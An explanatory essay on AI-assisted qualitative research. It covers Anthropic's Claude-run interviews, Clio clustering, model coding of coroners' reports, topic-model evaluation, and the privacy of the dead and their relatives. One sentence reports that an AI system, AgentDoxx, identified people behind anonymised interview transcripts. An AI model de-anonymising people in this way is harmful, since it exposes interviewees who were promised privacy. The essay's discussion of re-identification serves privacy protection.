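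In the survey, 86% of the general group reported that AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% mentioned a stigma attached to using AI at work, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. All 125 creative workers mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work. They may all have mentioned this because the interviewer raised the subject, since Anthropic had included its research goals and its hypotheses about each group in the interviewer's instructions.

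Outsiders can look into this because the participants agreed to let Anthropic publish the full transcripts. Publishing them carries a risk, since *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes an AI system that identified some of the people behind anonymised interviews about science, work and creativity. Anthropic published selected quotes from the larger study.

Anthropic also compared the pilot interviews with people's actual use of Claude. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as helping them with a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. In the Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed, the split was 47% to 49%. The company suggests several explanations, including that the two groups of people differed, that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, and that people may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. The interview figures also count people,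 while the conversation figures count tasks. The comparison can't show that participants misdescribed themselves, but it is a good reason not to treat their descriptions as a measure of what they do.

### Clio and the planted topics

Anthropic had used clustering on a larger scale before it began interviewing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system for studying what people do with Claude without anyone reading their conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which adjusts a chosen number of cluster centres until they stop moving. Claude then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, writes a name and description for it, and sorts the clusters into broader categories. Running the system on 100,000 conversations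 cost about $49.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats on known topics. They started with broad categories, divided these into narrower ones, and produced chats for each. Clio then formed its own small clusters from the chats and matched each cluster to a broad category. It recovered the original distribution with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

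This is useful evidence because the test could have failed if the summaries had lost the topic, the embeddings had grouped chats by style, or a cluster had mixed several subjects. If the system couldn't recover deliberately planted topics, there would be no reason to trust its results on real conversations.

The result is less reassuring for rare topics. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, which suggests there were about 20 categories. If the 6% of chats that were misclassified were spread evenly among them, each category would receive about 0.3% of all chats by mistake. That would hardly matter for a category with 10% of the chats, but it would double the size of one with 0.3%.

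The test also can't show that the categories Clio finds in real conversations are the right ones. Every synthetic chat was generated to fit a category, and the scoring treated that category as the correct answer. But a real user's request for a poem to read at her mother's funeral is about writing, grief and family, and the best category depends on what the analyst wants to know. Clio's grouping would also change with the question Claude answered in its summaries.

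Real conversations may not fall into separate groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuous spread of types, which k-means divides into neighbourhoods, much as it would cut a single bell curve in two.

Some examples in the paper, taken from a public collection of chats called WildChat, show how a category can be correct but uninformative. One user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor. Both requests fell under the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst who looked only at the top level would learn almost nothing about either user.

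### Outside researchers try the tool

Anthropic later renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The agreements allowed Anthropic to review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but not to block inconvenient findings.

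The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo). Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive feelings in users. METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. The two correlated, which is stronger evidence than agreement between two readers of the same text.

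For privacy reasons, the researchers saw only the final categories and their sizes. Before the main run, each group tested its questions on WildChat, where it could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had led to misleading descriptions. Rechecking the questions on the new collection is hard when nobody may read the records.

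Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes several weaknesses of the tool. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Cluster names can also be exaggerated, with legal guidance labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging labelled "overconfidence". About 10% of conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. The accuracy figures in the original paper apply only to topics, so researchers shouldn't cite them for judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

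According to the same document, two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to explore what each category contains. In the 81,000-interview study, Anthropic roughly followed this advice by using clusters to propose categories and a separate round of coding to count them. It also included a code for people with no concerns, but assigning each person a single main wish is closer to the forced choice that the document warns against.

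### One model in several roles

Because Claude both conducted the interviews and coded the answers, checking its codes by hand can't reveal a bias that affected both steps. Suppose Claude tends to assume that people who want to work faster really want more time with their families. It would steer follow-up questions towards family and later code the answers as time freedom. A person checking the codes would find them correct, because the transcript would be about family.

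Using another company's model to code the interviews would test only the coding, and models from different companies can share mistakes. To test the interviewing, Anthropic would have to randomly assign some respondents to other interviewers, preferably including some humans, and see whether the main wishes changed.

Respondents may also be polite about Claude because Claude is interviewing them. Anthropic argues the opposite in the appendix that benn quotes. It says people discussed grief, mental health crises and failed relationships more openly than its human researchers usually hear, perhaps because there is "little social cost to vulnerability" when the listener isn't a person. Both could be true, since someone can be frank about a divorce and still generous about the product. Telling a random half of respondents that an independent university was running the interviews would help separate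 the two effects.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answers, which it uses to improve its models and services as well as for research. The March article does report unfavourable findings. It includes a respondent who lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead, and 18.9% of respondents are in a category called "AI hasn't delivered". But a company can design a study in a way that favours its product without suppressing any results.

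Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, used a rating scale weighted towards gains. Claude rated how AI had changed each person's productivity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and everything from 3 upwards was a gain. The average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". Ratings chosen at random would average 4, which is a clear improvement on this scale. Another 42% of respondents gave no clear indication either way.

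### Is it qualitative research?

Anthropic argues that researchers have always had to choose between interviewing people in depth and interviewing many of them, and that an AI interviewer lets them do both. Surveys and usage data show what people do with AI, while open-ended conversations help to explain why. The economists Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) make a similar argument in *Conversations at Scale*. They built a free platform for AI-led interviews, which they see as a bridge between qualitative and quantitative methods.

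Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, reply that an AI tool can produce qualitative data but can't conduct qualitative inquiry. In their account, a good interviewer draws on their own life history and their relationship to the people in the study (positionality). For example, someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more readily to an interviewer from a similar background. A good interviewer also keeps asking how their own assumptions affect the conversation, and tells readers about it (reflexivity). Claude has no such background, and Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not specify the instructions behind Claude's follow-up questions.

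The complaint about instructions is the easiest to fix, because Anthropic could publish them. The claim that people open up more to someone like themselves is testable, and it conflicts with Anthropic's view that people open up more to a machine. There is also a dispute over whether a machine's reading of an answer counts as interpretation.

There is a little experimental evidence on the interviews themselves. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI or a trained but inexperienced human. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from students. Only students in the AI group skipped questions.

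*AInterviewer* (2026), which covers the same experiment, attributes the extra text to speed, since a person takes longer to compose and type a question. Answers given to the human interviewers were slightly more specific (3.8 against 3.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment, with only 41 students, was too small to rule out a real loss of quality. It also compared the AI with novices in a text chat, not with an experienced researcher interviewing in person.

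*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends using AI interviewers to complement human ones for short, focused, low-risk work. Anthropic's interviews were short and focused but not always low-risk, since respondents included a Ukrainian soldier describing the dead around him and a woman grieving for her mother.

Another objection is that researchers miss what they would learn by being there. benn compares the study with the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, for which almost 400 people spent about two years interviewing some 60,000 participants in 23 countries. A note-taker in Bosnia and Herzegovina cried during one discussion, and researchers in Uzbekistan wrote that the work had changed how they saw their own country. benn wonders whether reading a machine's summaries of what people said counts as listening to them, though Anthropic's team also reported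 being moved by what they read. The objection doesn't affect the accuracy of the percentages. It matters more for decisions that depend on understanding a particular kind of life, such as how Claude should respond to someone who is bereaved.

### Respondents and "people"

In the March article, Anthropic writes that "67% of people view AI positively" worldwide. The study can't support that claim, because everyone in it had a Claude account and chose to take part. With 80,508 respondents, the margin of error from chance alone is about a third of a percentage point. That margin doesn't include bias from who accepted the invitation, and inviting ten times as many users would not remove that bias. If half of Claude's users viewed AI positively and they were twice as likely as the others to accept, two thirds of the respondents would be positive, almost exactly the share Anthropic found.

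The views of people who use AI heavily are a poor guide to everyone else's. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov and weighted the results to match the population. Asked to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list, 48% included curing diseases. Among the Claude users interviewed, only 9.4% had solving society's problems, including disease, as their main wish. Job loss was the most common fear in the survey, at 64%, but it worried 54% of people who used AI at work every day, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all.

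The form of the question makes a larger difference. In Claude's interviews, about 25% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy as a concern, less than half the rate among Americans in the poll who used AI at work every day. The groups are not identical, but much of the gap is probably because poll respondents were given a list of harms, while Claude's interviewees had to think of their own. Someone who doesn't mention a fear in a 10-minute chat may still have it. In the economics analysis, Anthropic acknowledges that its measures depend on what respondents happened to mention, and recommends confirming the findings with surveys that ask directly.

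The interviews show that many Claude users, in many countries, hope AI will give them time for their families, and that others find it unreliable or worry about losing the ability to think for themselves. These findings hold as long as the transcripts are genuine and the coding is roughly accurate. They are also not very surprising, and a participant who wrote about the study in *anthropic research subject #80,508* thought they were "about what you'd expect".

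Large differences among the respondents, such as the one over surveillance, are reasonable leads for further research, although how Claude users differ from the general population may vary between countries such as Japan and France. The order of the wishes is weaker evidence, even about Claude users, because it depends on the follow-up questions and on where the categories are divided. To find out what people in general want, Anthropic could have Claude ask the magic-wand question to a few thousand members of a representative panel like YouGov's, including people who have never used a chatbot.

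## Who decides what a theme means: human and machine readings compared

In Anthropic's study, software helped create the categories and also counted the answers in each. The task is easier when people have already chosen the categories. A model may then do better than an official review, as one did in 2025 with coroners' reports on child suicides.

### Child suicides in coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to anyone they believe should act to prevent further deaths. In February 2025, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a review of 37 such reports from January 2015 to November 2023 about children who had died by suicide. One researcher coded the coroners' concerns, and a second then coded them independently. They agreed on 66% of the codes at first and settled nearly all the rest by discussion. This produced a coding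 frame, a fixed list of six themes and 23 sub-themes such as "risk assessment" and "inadequate staffing".

Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, repeated the review with PFD Toolkit, a free program that has a language model read the reports. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it processed all 4,249 reports published between July 2013 and November 2023 in just over eight minutes and identified 72 reports of child suicides. Ten of those dated from before 2015, so the fair comparison is 62 against the original review's 37.

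Three clinicians then read 144 reports without knowing which half the model had flagged. After they had settled their disagreements, the model matched their judgement on 91% of the reports (kappa 0.82), which leaves about 13 mistakes. Even if the model had wrongly flagged all 13, and all came from the ONS's period, 49 real cases would remain. The toolkit therefore almost certainly found reports that the official review had missed.

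The test is much less informative about what the toolkit itself missed. The clinicians read 72 of the 4,177 reports that the model had left unflagged. If 40 of those 4,177 reports described child suicides, a random sample of 72 would include fewer than one of them on average.

The result also doesn't show that the model reads better than people, because the ONS researchers probably never opened most of the reports they missed. They searched by the tags on the judiciary's website, where a report needed the "child death" tag as well as one for suicide or mental health. Osian and colleagues cite earlier research that found no tags on around 70% of reports. Slides by Carter (2026) quote another study, in which only one in five suicides had the correct tag. The ONS listed missing tags as a limitation of its study. A person who read all 4,249 reports might have found as many cases as the model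 did, but would have taken far longer than the model's eight minutes.

The model also applied the ONS's coding frame to its 72 reports, but the clinicians judged only whether each report concerned a child suicide, not whether the coding was right. Osian and colleagues conclude that the toolkit can reliably reproduce a thematic review, which is a broader claim than they tested. Comparing the two sets of totals doesn't help much to check the coding, since the ONS counted every mention of a concern and the toolkit counted reports.

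Both teams counted the reports sent to each type of organisation, so these figures can be compared. The ONS found that coroners had sent 12 of its 37 reports to a professional body, while the toolkit found 8 of 72. If the 72 include the ONS's 37, as they should, the toolkit should have found at least 12. Either the toolkit missed some of the ONS's reports, or the two teams meant different things by "professional body". The second explanation is plausible because the ONS had not defined the term, so Osian and colleagues wrote their own definition.

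### Spotting the intruder

Without a coding frame, a program has to propose the groups, and somebody has to decide whether each one means anything. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test for topic models called word intrusion. It mixes the five most probable words in a topic with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. People then try to pick out the intruder.

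When asked which word doesn't belong in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people choose "apple". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, and are right about one time in six. The share of people who find the intruding word measures the topic's coherence, which *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes as a reader's sense that the words point to a recognisable category.

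Chang and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of topic model, using articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. Researchers had usually compared such models by how well they predicted the words in documents left out of training. The kind of model that generally predicted best did worst with human judges. In one topic from another model, the words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

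A model can predict words well without finding meaningful topics, because any regularity in how words occur together improves its predictions, whether or not it amounts to an idea. If a newspaper covered a long fight over taxi licences, "taxis" would help to predict the words in its political articles. A model can also predict better by splitting a subject into topics so fine that people can't tell them apart. But the test itself may explain part of the poor result. The model that predicted best allows for topics that tend to occur together, so its intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot.

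Researchers have since turned to automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words appear near one another, but these can also mislead. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science. Top2Vec had the best coherence scores, but philosophy students found only 69% of its intruders, the lowest share for any method. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence scores but the highest share of intruders found, at 90%. Some of BERTopic's intruders were easier to spot, but it still ranked first after the researchers adjusted for this. Coroners' reports and case notes are also full of specialised language, so a good coherence score may be just as misleading for them.

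Prouteau and colleagues added a test for mixed topics. They showed students eight words, half of them in bold to suggest a possible division, and asked whether the words came from one topic or two similar ones. The students often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.27). The researchers had chosen the most similar pairs of topics, but those are the pairs an analyst is most likely to confuse.

Both tests assess only a topic's words, not the records behind them. The "cleanliness" topic from the violent-death reports would probably pass the word intrusion test easily, since "filthy" and "tidy" clearly belong together, even though they describe opposite kinds of home.

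### Fewer and larger themes

When a language model words the themes, comparing its coding with a person's tests only whether they agree on which answers contain each theme. The median kappa of 0.65 in the survey by Wang and colleagues measures this agreement, so it can't show whether people would have chosen the same themes.

The model's themes left out discrimination. If it came up as often in the whole survey as in the sample the researchers read, about 50 people mentioned it, and a sociologist studying racism would very likely have made it a theme. Wang and colleagues explain that a method limited to 32 themes favours frequent ideas. That makes sense for a summary, but how often people mention something is a poor guide to how much it matters.

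The researchers also found that neighbouring themes partly covered some of the missing ideas. Hispanic identity, for example, overlapped with a theme about Spanish. The full wording of that theme includes Spanish as part of a family's identity, so the model correctly applied it to a Mexican-American respondent who had never learned the language. Shortening the theme to "speaks Spanish" for a chart would misdescribe this person.

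*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, August 2026) compares a model's themes directly with a researcher's. It uses five Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s, divided into 291 passages. The researcher and a small model, Mistral 7B, each gave the passages short codes, such as "work history", then grouped the codes into themes.

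| | Researcher | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Themes | 19 | 10 |
| Average codes per theme | 21 | 47 |
| Codes in the largest theme | 54 | 148 |
| Codes in the smallest theme | 4 | 2 |

The model's largest theme contained almost a third of all its codes, compared with about a seventh for the researcher's.

The procedure may explain much of this difference. The model drafted its first themes from 12 randomly chosen codes, then took the remaining codes one at a time and put each into an existing theme if it could. It considered new themes only when 20 codes had failed to fit. The earliest themes therefore shaped how the model grouped later codes, while the researcher could look back over the whole set. A larger model with a different procedure might have produced more themes. The researcher's 19 isn't the correct number of themes, since a second researcher might have settled on 12.

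### Two honest labels for one cluster

Suppose a council interviews older people who live alone, and a clustering program puts 200 of them in one cluster. These six invented answers come from it:

1. I stopped going to the lunch club when they cut the bus.
2. They offered me a carer. I said no, I've always managed.
3. I rang the surgery three times and gave up.
4. I don't want strangers in the house.
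5. I told the nurse I was fine. She's got people worse off than me.
6. My daughter does the shopping. I don't like to ask for more.

One analyst labels the cluster "reluctance to accept help", thinking of the carer and the strangers. Another labels it "help out of reach", thinking of the bus and the surgery. The answers about the nurse and the daughter could support either label. Suppose 90 of the 200 people turned help down, 80 wanted help but couldn't get it, and 30 could be described either way. The first label then fits 120 people and the second 110, so each analyst can truthfully claim a majority. But the first label suggests a campaign to persuade older people to accept carers, while the second suggests bringing back the bus.

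A language model might label the cluster "navigating independence in later life". This sounds better than either of the other labels, but it fits all 200 people only because it would fit almost any interview with an older person. It doesn't show that the cluster contains two groups with nearly opposite needs.

Something similar happened in the Danish study. Mistral named one theme "Struggles in Education" and described it as a shared experience of difficulty at school, including bad relations with teachers. The three codes Jeldtoft and Yousef give as examples are economic hardship, a traditional lifestyle and limited access to healthcare for children. Some of these may have been connected with school in the original passages, but a reader who saw only the name and description would not guess that the theme contained them.

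People's labels can also change the message. The ONS's bulletin has a theme called "multiple services involved in care". The journal version, *A thematic analysis of Prevention of Future Death reports for children* (Sharland, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), covers the same concerns under the heading "Disconnected care system". The first name could describe a child whose services worked well together. The second is a criticism of the services, and it is closer to what coroners had written, since the most common concern in the theme was that care was disconnected.

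### When models agree with each other

One response to doubtful labels is to run the analysis several times and keep the themes that recur. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026) had three models each run six analyses of one interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine. Each model's runs agreed closely with one another, with average kappas from 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers suggest that themes found in at least five of the six runs need "minimal human review".

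The paper acknowledges that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, and it had no human analysis for comparison. Its results show why the recommendation is risky. Only one theme appeared in all six runs of any model, and it was "Integration of Art and Psychedelics", the subject of the interview. Repetition favours whatever is most obvious in a text. A remark that would make an experienced researcher stop and reread the page may appear in only one run out of six, and the procedure would drop it.

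It can also be hard to decide whether two runs agree. According to Jain and colleagues, the theme "Creative Liberation" appeared in the results from Claude and GPT-4o but not among Gemini's recurring themes. But Gemini's list included "Overcoming Creative Blocks", about a client who got past perfectionism and began to paint, which is very close to how Claude described its theme. The program treated two themes as the same if the similarity of their embeddings passed a threshold, so the measured agreement depends partly on where the researchers set it.

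Repeated runs of one model show only how much its answers vary by chance, because every run has the same biases. Comparing models from different companies is better, but these models aren't fully independent because they are trained on much of the same public text. For example, a widow might tell an interviewer that she is "keeping busy" and mean that she can't bear to sit still. If advice columns and self-help books usually treat keeping busy as healthy, several models may label her answer "resilience".

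Suppose three models each misread 20% of such answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together on 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the mistakes all came from the same books and columns, the three could be wrong together on nearly 20%, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Asking some of the widows whether the label fits would be a better check than adding a fourth model.

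### Can interpretation be delegated?

Many researchers object to handing this work to a model. In thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in 2006, a researcher codes the material and groups the codes into themes. The reflexive version also requires researchers to question themselves, as Cotter and colleagues expect a good interviewer to do. Braun, Clarke and others hold that researchers cannot delegate this interpretation to a machine.

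In their view, a researcher makes themes by reading with a purpose rather than finding them in the transcripts, and two researchers may make different themes from the same interviews without either being wrong. That would make agreement between coders the wrong test, and the 66% initial agreement at the ONS would be no cause for concern. A model that delivers finished themes also removes the weeks of rereading through which a researcher comes to understand the people interviewed.

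*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo et al., 2025) reports a milder version of this view from a workshop of 25 experienced software-engineering researchers. The participants expected models to save time and make larger studies possible, but they worried about bias, lost context and results that nobody could reproduce. They concluded that models can support interpretation but not replace it. The organisers had given them a scheme in which people review the model's work at every stage, so the exercise partly presupposed this conclusion.

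Others treat a theme as a measurement. If researchers find that a quarter of children in a set of reports had an autism diagnosis, or that most older people in a survey refuse help, someone else who checks the records should get roughly the same figure. Jain and colleagues take this approach when they measure agreement between runs, as do Wang and colleagues when they compare a model's coding with people's.

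The reflexive argument is strong for a close reading of 15 interviews, where the aim is understanding and a second interpretation is welcome. It is much weaker when a theme is reported as a percentage. If a council moves money from buses to a publicity campaign because 200 people were labelled "reluctant to accept help", it is relying on a count that is wrong if 80 of them wanted help.

The two sides also have more in common than the dispute suggests. Braun and Clarke's own standards, as Jeldtoft and Yousef summarise them, include coding the whole dataset thoroughly and linking the codes and themes clearly to the material. Outsiders can check whether a study meets both standards without believing that there is one right set of themes.

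People who count themes still need someone who knows the subject. The toolkit coded 27 of its 72 reports for concerns about risk assessment. An official who saw only that number might order more risk assessments. But the ONS attached a warning to this sub-theme, because national guidelines have advised since September 2022 against using risk assessment tools to predict suicide. It kept the sub-theme because such tools were relevant when coroners wrote the reports.

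### Correcting a model or deferring to it

Everyone in the dispute who accepts some use of models wants people to review the results. Review protects against mistakes only if reviewers notice them, and a well-written label may make mistakes harder to notice.

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) showed four experts 24 passages from interviews with software engineers about well-being. Each passage came with one set of codes by researchers and one by a model, and the experts did not know which was which. They preferred the model's codes 58 times out of 95 (61%). But one expert chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23, while the other three together chose them 38 times out of 72 (53%), close to an even split.

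The researchers suspect that the experts preferred the model's codes partly for their wording, since the experts described them as concise and well formulated even when some of the codes missed what the speaker had meant. In a second round, the experts rated only the model's codes, on a scale from 1 to 4. The model's explanations of why it had chosen each passage received the highest average, 3.21, and its balance of surface and deeper meanings received the lowest, 2.59. The experts commented that a persuasive explanation could make them overrate a weak code.

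Jeldtoft and Yousef found a similar gap, again with blind ratings. On a five-point scale, two experts gave the model 3.40 for how well its codes covered a passage and gave human coders 3.13. For the reasons given for the codes, the model scored 3.80 and the human coders 2.73. The test used just five passages, and the human coders may have put less effort into writing out their reasons. Still, the experts liked the small model's justifications considerably more than those of experienced researchers, although its codes were only about as good, so the quality of an explanation is a poor guide to the quality of the code.

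People do correct models when asked to look for faults. The experts in the software study gave low marks to one of the model's nine themes, about supportive organisations and leadership, and proposed merging it into another. In a worked example by Ornelas and colleagues, researchers merged redundant codes, reworded vague ones and threw out those that oversimplified what people had said.

None of these studies tested deference directly. The experts in the blind comparisons couldn't defer to a machine, since they didn't know which codes came from one, and people grading a model's work against a list of criteria are probably more critical than an analyst with a deadline. To test deference directly, researchers could give analysts the same mixed cluster with no label, a fluent label, or a deliberately wrong one. If fewer analysts noticed the two groups in the cluster when they saw the fluent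 label, the label would be the cause.

### A workable review

A good review starts with the original records, not the model's summary of them. For each theme or cluster, a reader could check 30 random records and the 10 that the program scored as fitting worst. If 10% of a cluster doesn't belong there, 30 random records will include at least one misfit about 96% of the time. In the cluster of older people, where "reluctance to accept help" is wrong for 80 of the 200, even five random records would include at least one of those 80 people 92% of the time.

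Two people should write their own labels before they see the model's label or its reasons. Osian and colleagues similarly kept the model's answers from the clinicians. Each reader should also write down what would count against the label. For "reluctance to accept help", that would be somebody who had asked for help and been turned away. The readers can then exchange labels, code a fresh random sample for each label, and compare how many records fit.

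Researchers should also look for counterexamples outside the cluster. If people in the other clusters refuse help just as often, refusal isn't what sets this cluster apart, however well the label describes the people in it. People who have lived through similar events may notice problems that researchers don't. Sharland and colleagues discussed their emerging themes with adults who had lost a child or other relative to suicide, or were supporting one with suicidal thoughts.

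Finally, anyone who doubts a claim should be able to trace it back through the theme and the code to a passage in a particular record. Early versions of the prompt used by Martinez Montes and colleagues led the model to invent passages. The final version required an exact quotation with its interview and line number, and the researchers checked the quotations against the transcripts. Jeldtoft and Yousef had an ordinary program keep the links between passages, codes and themes, so the model could not invent one. A real quotation can still be unusual, so the trail should also include how many of the randomly chosen records fitted the theme and which ones contradicted it.

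At three minutes a record, reading 40 records takes two hours per theme, so 20 themes would take each reader about a working week, plus time for the fresh samples. If the readers still prefer different labels, they can publish both, with the number of records that fit each.

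## Privacy of the dead, their relatives and interviewees

Tracing a theme back to a passage, or reading 30 random records, requires access to the records, many of which contain things people told almost nobody. When those people are dead, researchers may not need an ethics review. Cochran and colleagues needed neither approval nor consent for their suicide study, because their university does not count research on the dead as research on human participants. But the death reports they used also describe widows, parents and children, many of whom are still alive.

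### Whom the law protects

The US federal rule on research ethics, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, defines a human subject as a "living individual" whom the researcher interviews or examines, or about whom the researcher uses identifiable private information. A relative can therefore be a human subject even though the dead person isn't. If a report describes a widow's drinking and a researcher can readily tell who she is, the researcher is using identifiable private information about her. The suicide study probably still fell outside the rule, but only if nobody on the team could readily work out who the relatives were.

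Relatives named in published obituaries have a weaker claim, because the rule counts information as private only if people can reasonably expect it not to be made public. The rule also excludes public health surveillance, as well as biography, journalism and history about particular people. The surveillance exclusion probably covers the CDC's own collection of violent-death reports.

In the US, the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects identifiable health information for 50 years after a death, according to *Health Information of Deceased Individuals*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services. The department says this period balances the privacy of surviving relatives against the needs of historians, biographers and archivists. During that time, an executor can exercise the dead person's rights over the information, but a wide exception lets hospitals release records without the executor's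 permission for research solely on the dead. HIPAA also applies mainly to healthcare providers and insurers, so it doesn't cover an obituary or, usually, a police file.

Fifty years may be too short to protect the relatives. If a man dies at 40 and leaves a daughter of 10, she will be 60 when the protection of his records ends. HHS's *FAQ 1502* explains, however, that family history in a patient's own record stays protected even if the relatives it describes died more than 50 years ago.

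The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the dead at all. Its Recital 27, reprinted in Alston & Bird's *GDPR*, leaves member states free to make their own rules, and they have made different ones:

| Country | National rule on data about the dead |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Data protection law, including the GDPR, applies for 10 years after death |
| France | People can leave instructions about their data; without instructions, heirs have limited rights, mainly to settle the estate and close accounts |
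| Italy | People with an interest of their own, or with family reasons that deserve protection, can exercise the dead person's data rights |
| Spain | Relatives and heirs can ask to see, correct or erase the data, unless the dead person forbade it |

A researcher who collects records from all four countries therefore can't apply one rule to everyone in them. In Denmark, the researcher still has to treat the records of a person who died eight years ago much like those of a living person.

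Archive laws can keep records closed for decades. The European Archives Group's *Guidance on data protection for archive services* (2018) says that Italy closes information about health or sex life for 70 years, and records that could identify a mother who gave birth anonymously for 100 years. Romania closes documents about a person's private life until 40 years after the death. Archivists usually can't tell whether somebody in a file has died, so the group suggests presuming death only for people born more than 100 years ago. The same caution makes sense for relatives, since a child mentioned in a death report from 2020 could be alive in 2100.

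### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Suppose a man hid his schizophrenia from everyone except his doctor. Five years after his death, somebody works out that an anonymous record is his and publishes his name. Because the man is dead and had no family, it is not obvious that the publisher has wronged anyone.

Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once we die. On this view, exposing a dead person's records cannot harm them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed in *Harm to Others* (1984), arguing that people care about more than their own experiences. A man whose friends mock him behind his back seems worse off even if he never finds out. If people can be harmed without feeling it, it is harder to explain why the dead cannot be harmed.

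That leaves the problem of who suffers the harm, and when. Feinberg adopted the philosopher George Pitcher's answer that the victim is the man as he was when alive. He spent years guarding a secret, and the later exposure makes it true that his effort was going to fail. The exposure doesn't have to change the past. A sceptic can reply that a wish may go unfulfilled without leaving anyone worse off, and that we imagine the man's embarrassment only because we picture him watching.

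Feinberg's argument is more persuasive for a secret like this one than for ordinary research. Few people have any wish about whether a model may count mentions of insomnia in coroners' reports, and a percentage drawn from thousands of cases doesn't reveal any one man's secret. Even if the dead can be wronged, the wrong usually lies in identifying them or treating their records with contempt, not in counting them.

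Even if Epicurus was right that the dead cannot be harmed, there is still reason to protect their secrets, because patients tell doctors more if they expect confidentiality to last. If hospitals published patients' full records after they died, living patients would have reason to keep quiet about an addiction or an affair.

Relatives have their own claim to privacy, whether or not the dead have one. A widow can lose her job or her friends over what a report reveals about her marriage. A son may learn from a stranger that his father had an inherited disease. But relatives don't always want what the dead person wanted, or agree with each other. A daughter may want the world to know that her father abused her, while her brother wants the file closed. The father's wish for secrecy deserves little weight against her wish to speak about the abuse.

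The case for keeping such records available is strong. The European Archives Group points out that archives are necessary to enforce fundamental rights, and that without exemptions from data protection law, future archives would contain no personal data. Historians use such records to document political repression, and relatives of the officials responsible may object. Public health researchers can't get consent from the dead, but studying suicides may help prevent others.

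Asking relatives for permission would also distort the results. Suppose 30% of suicides involved abuse in the family, and relatives withdrew half of those records but only a tenth of the others. Of every 100 records, 15 with abuse and 63 without it would remain, so abuse would appear to be involved in 19% of suicides. A researcher couldn't detect the problem from the remaining records. This is a good argument for giving researchers access without a family veto, but it doesn't justify putting the reports online.

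### What a dead person's record reveals about the living

An obituary typically names the husband or wife, the children and sometimes the towns where they live. A death report can reveal much more. In the US violent-death system, abstractors draw on interviews and suicide notes, according to Mezuk and colleagues, so a narrative may include what a wife told police within hours of finding her husband's body, or an accusation from a note that the accused person has had no chance to answer.

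Removing names from records may not protect the people they describe. An invented narrative might read: "Veterinarian, 47, died at home. Brother drowned two weeks earlier. Wife said he had hit her in the past. Son in treatment for addiction." Suppose a local newspaper prints an obituary for a 47-year-old veterinarian who died shortly after his brother, and names his wife and son. Anyone who reads both texts can then learn the most sensitive facts, the violence and the addiction, which concern his living wife and son.

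The match works because each detail rules out most of the remaining candidates. If the details are roughly independent, the expected number of people who fit all of them is the size of the population multiplied by the share who fit each one:

expected matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …

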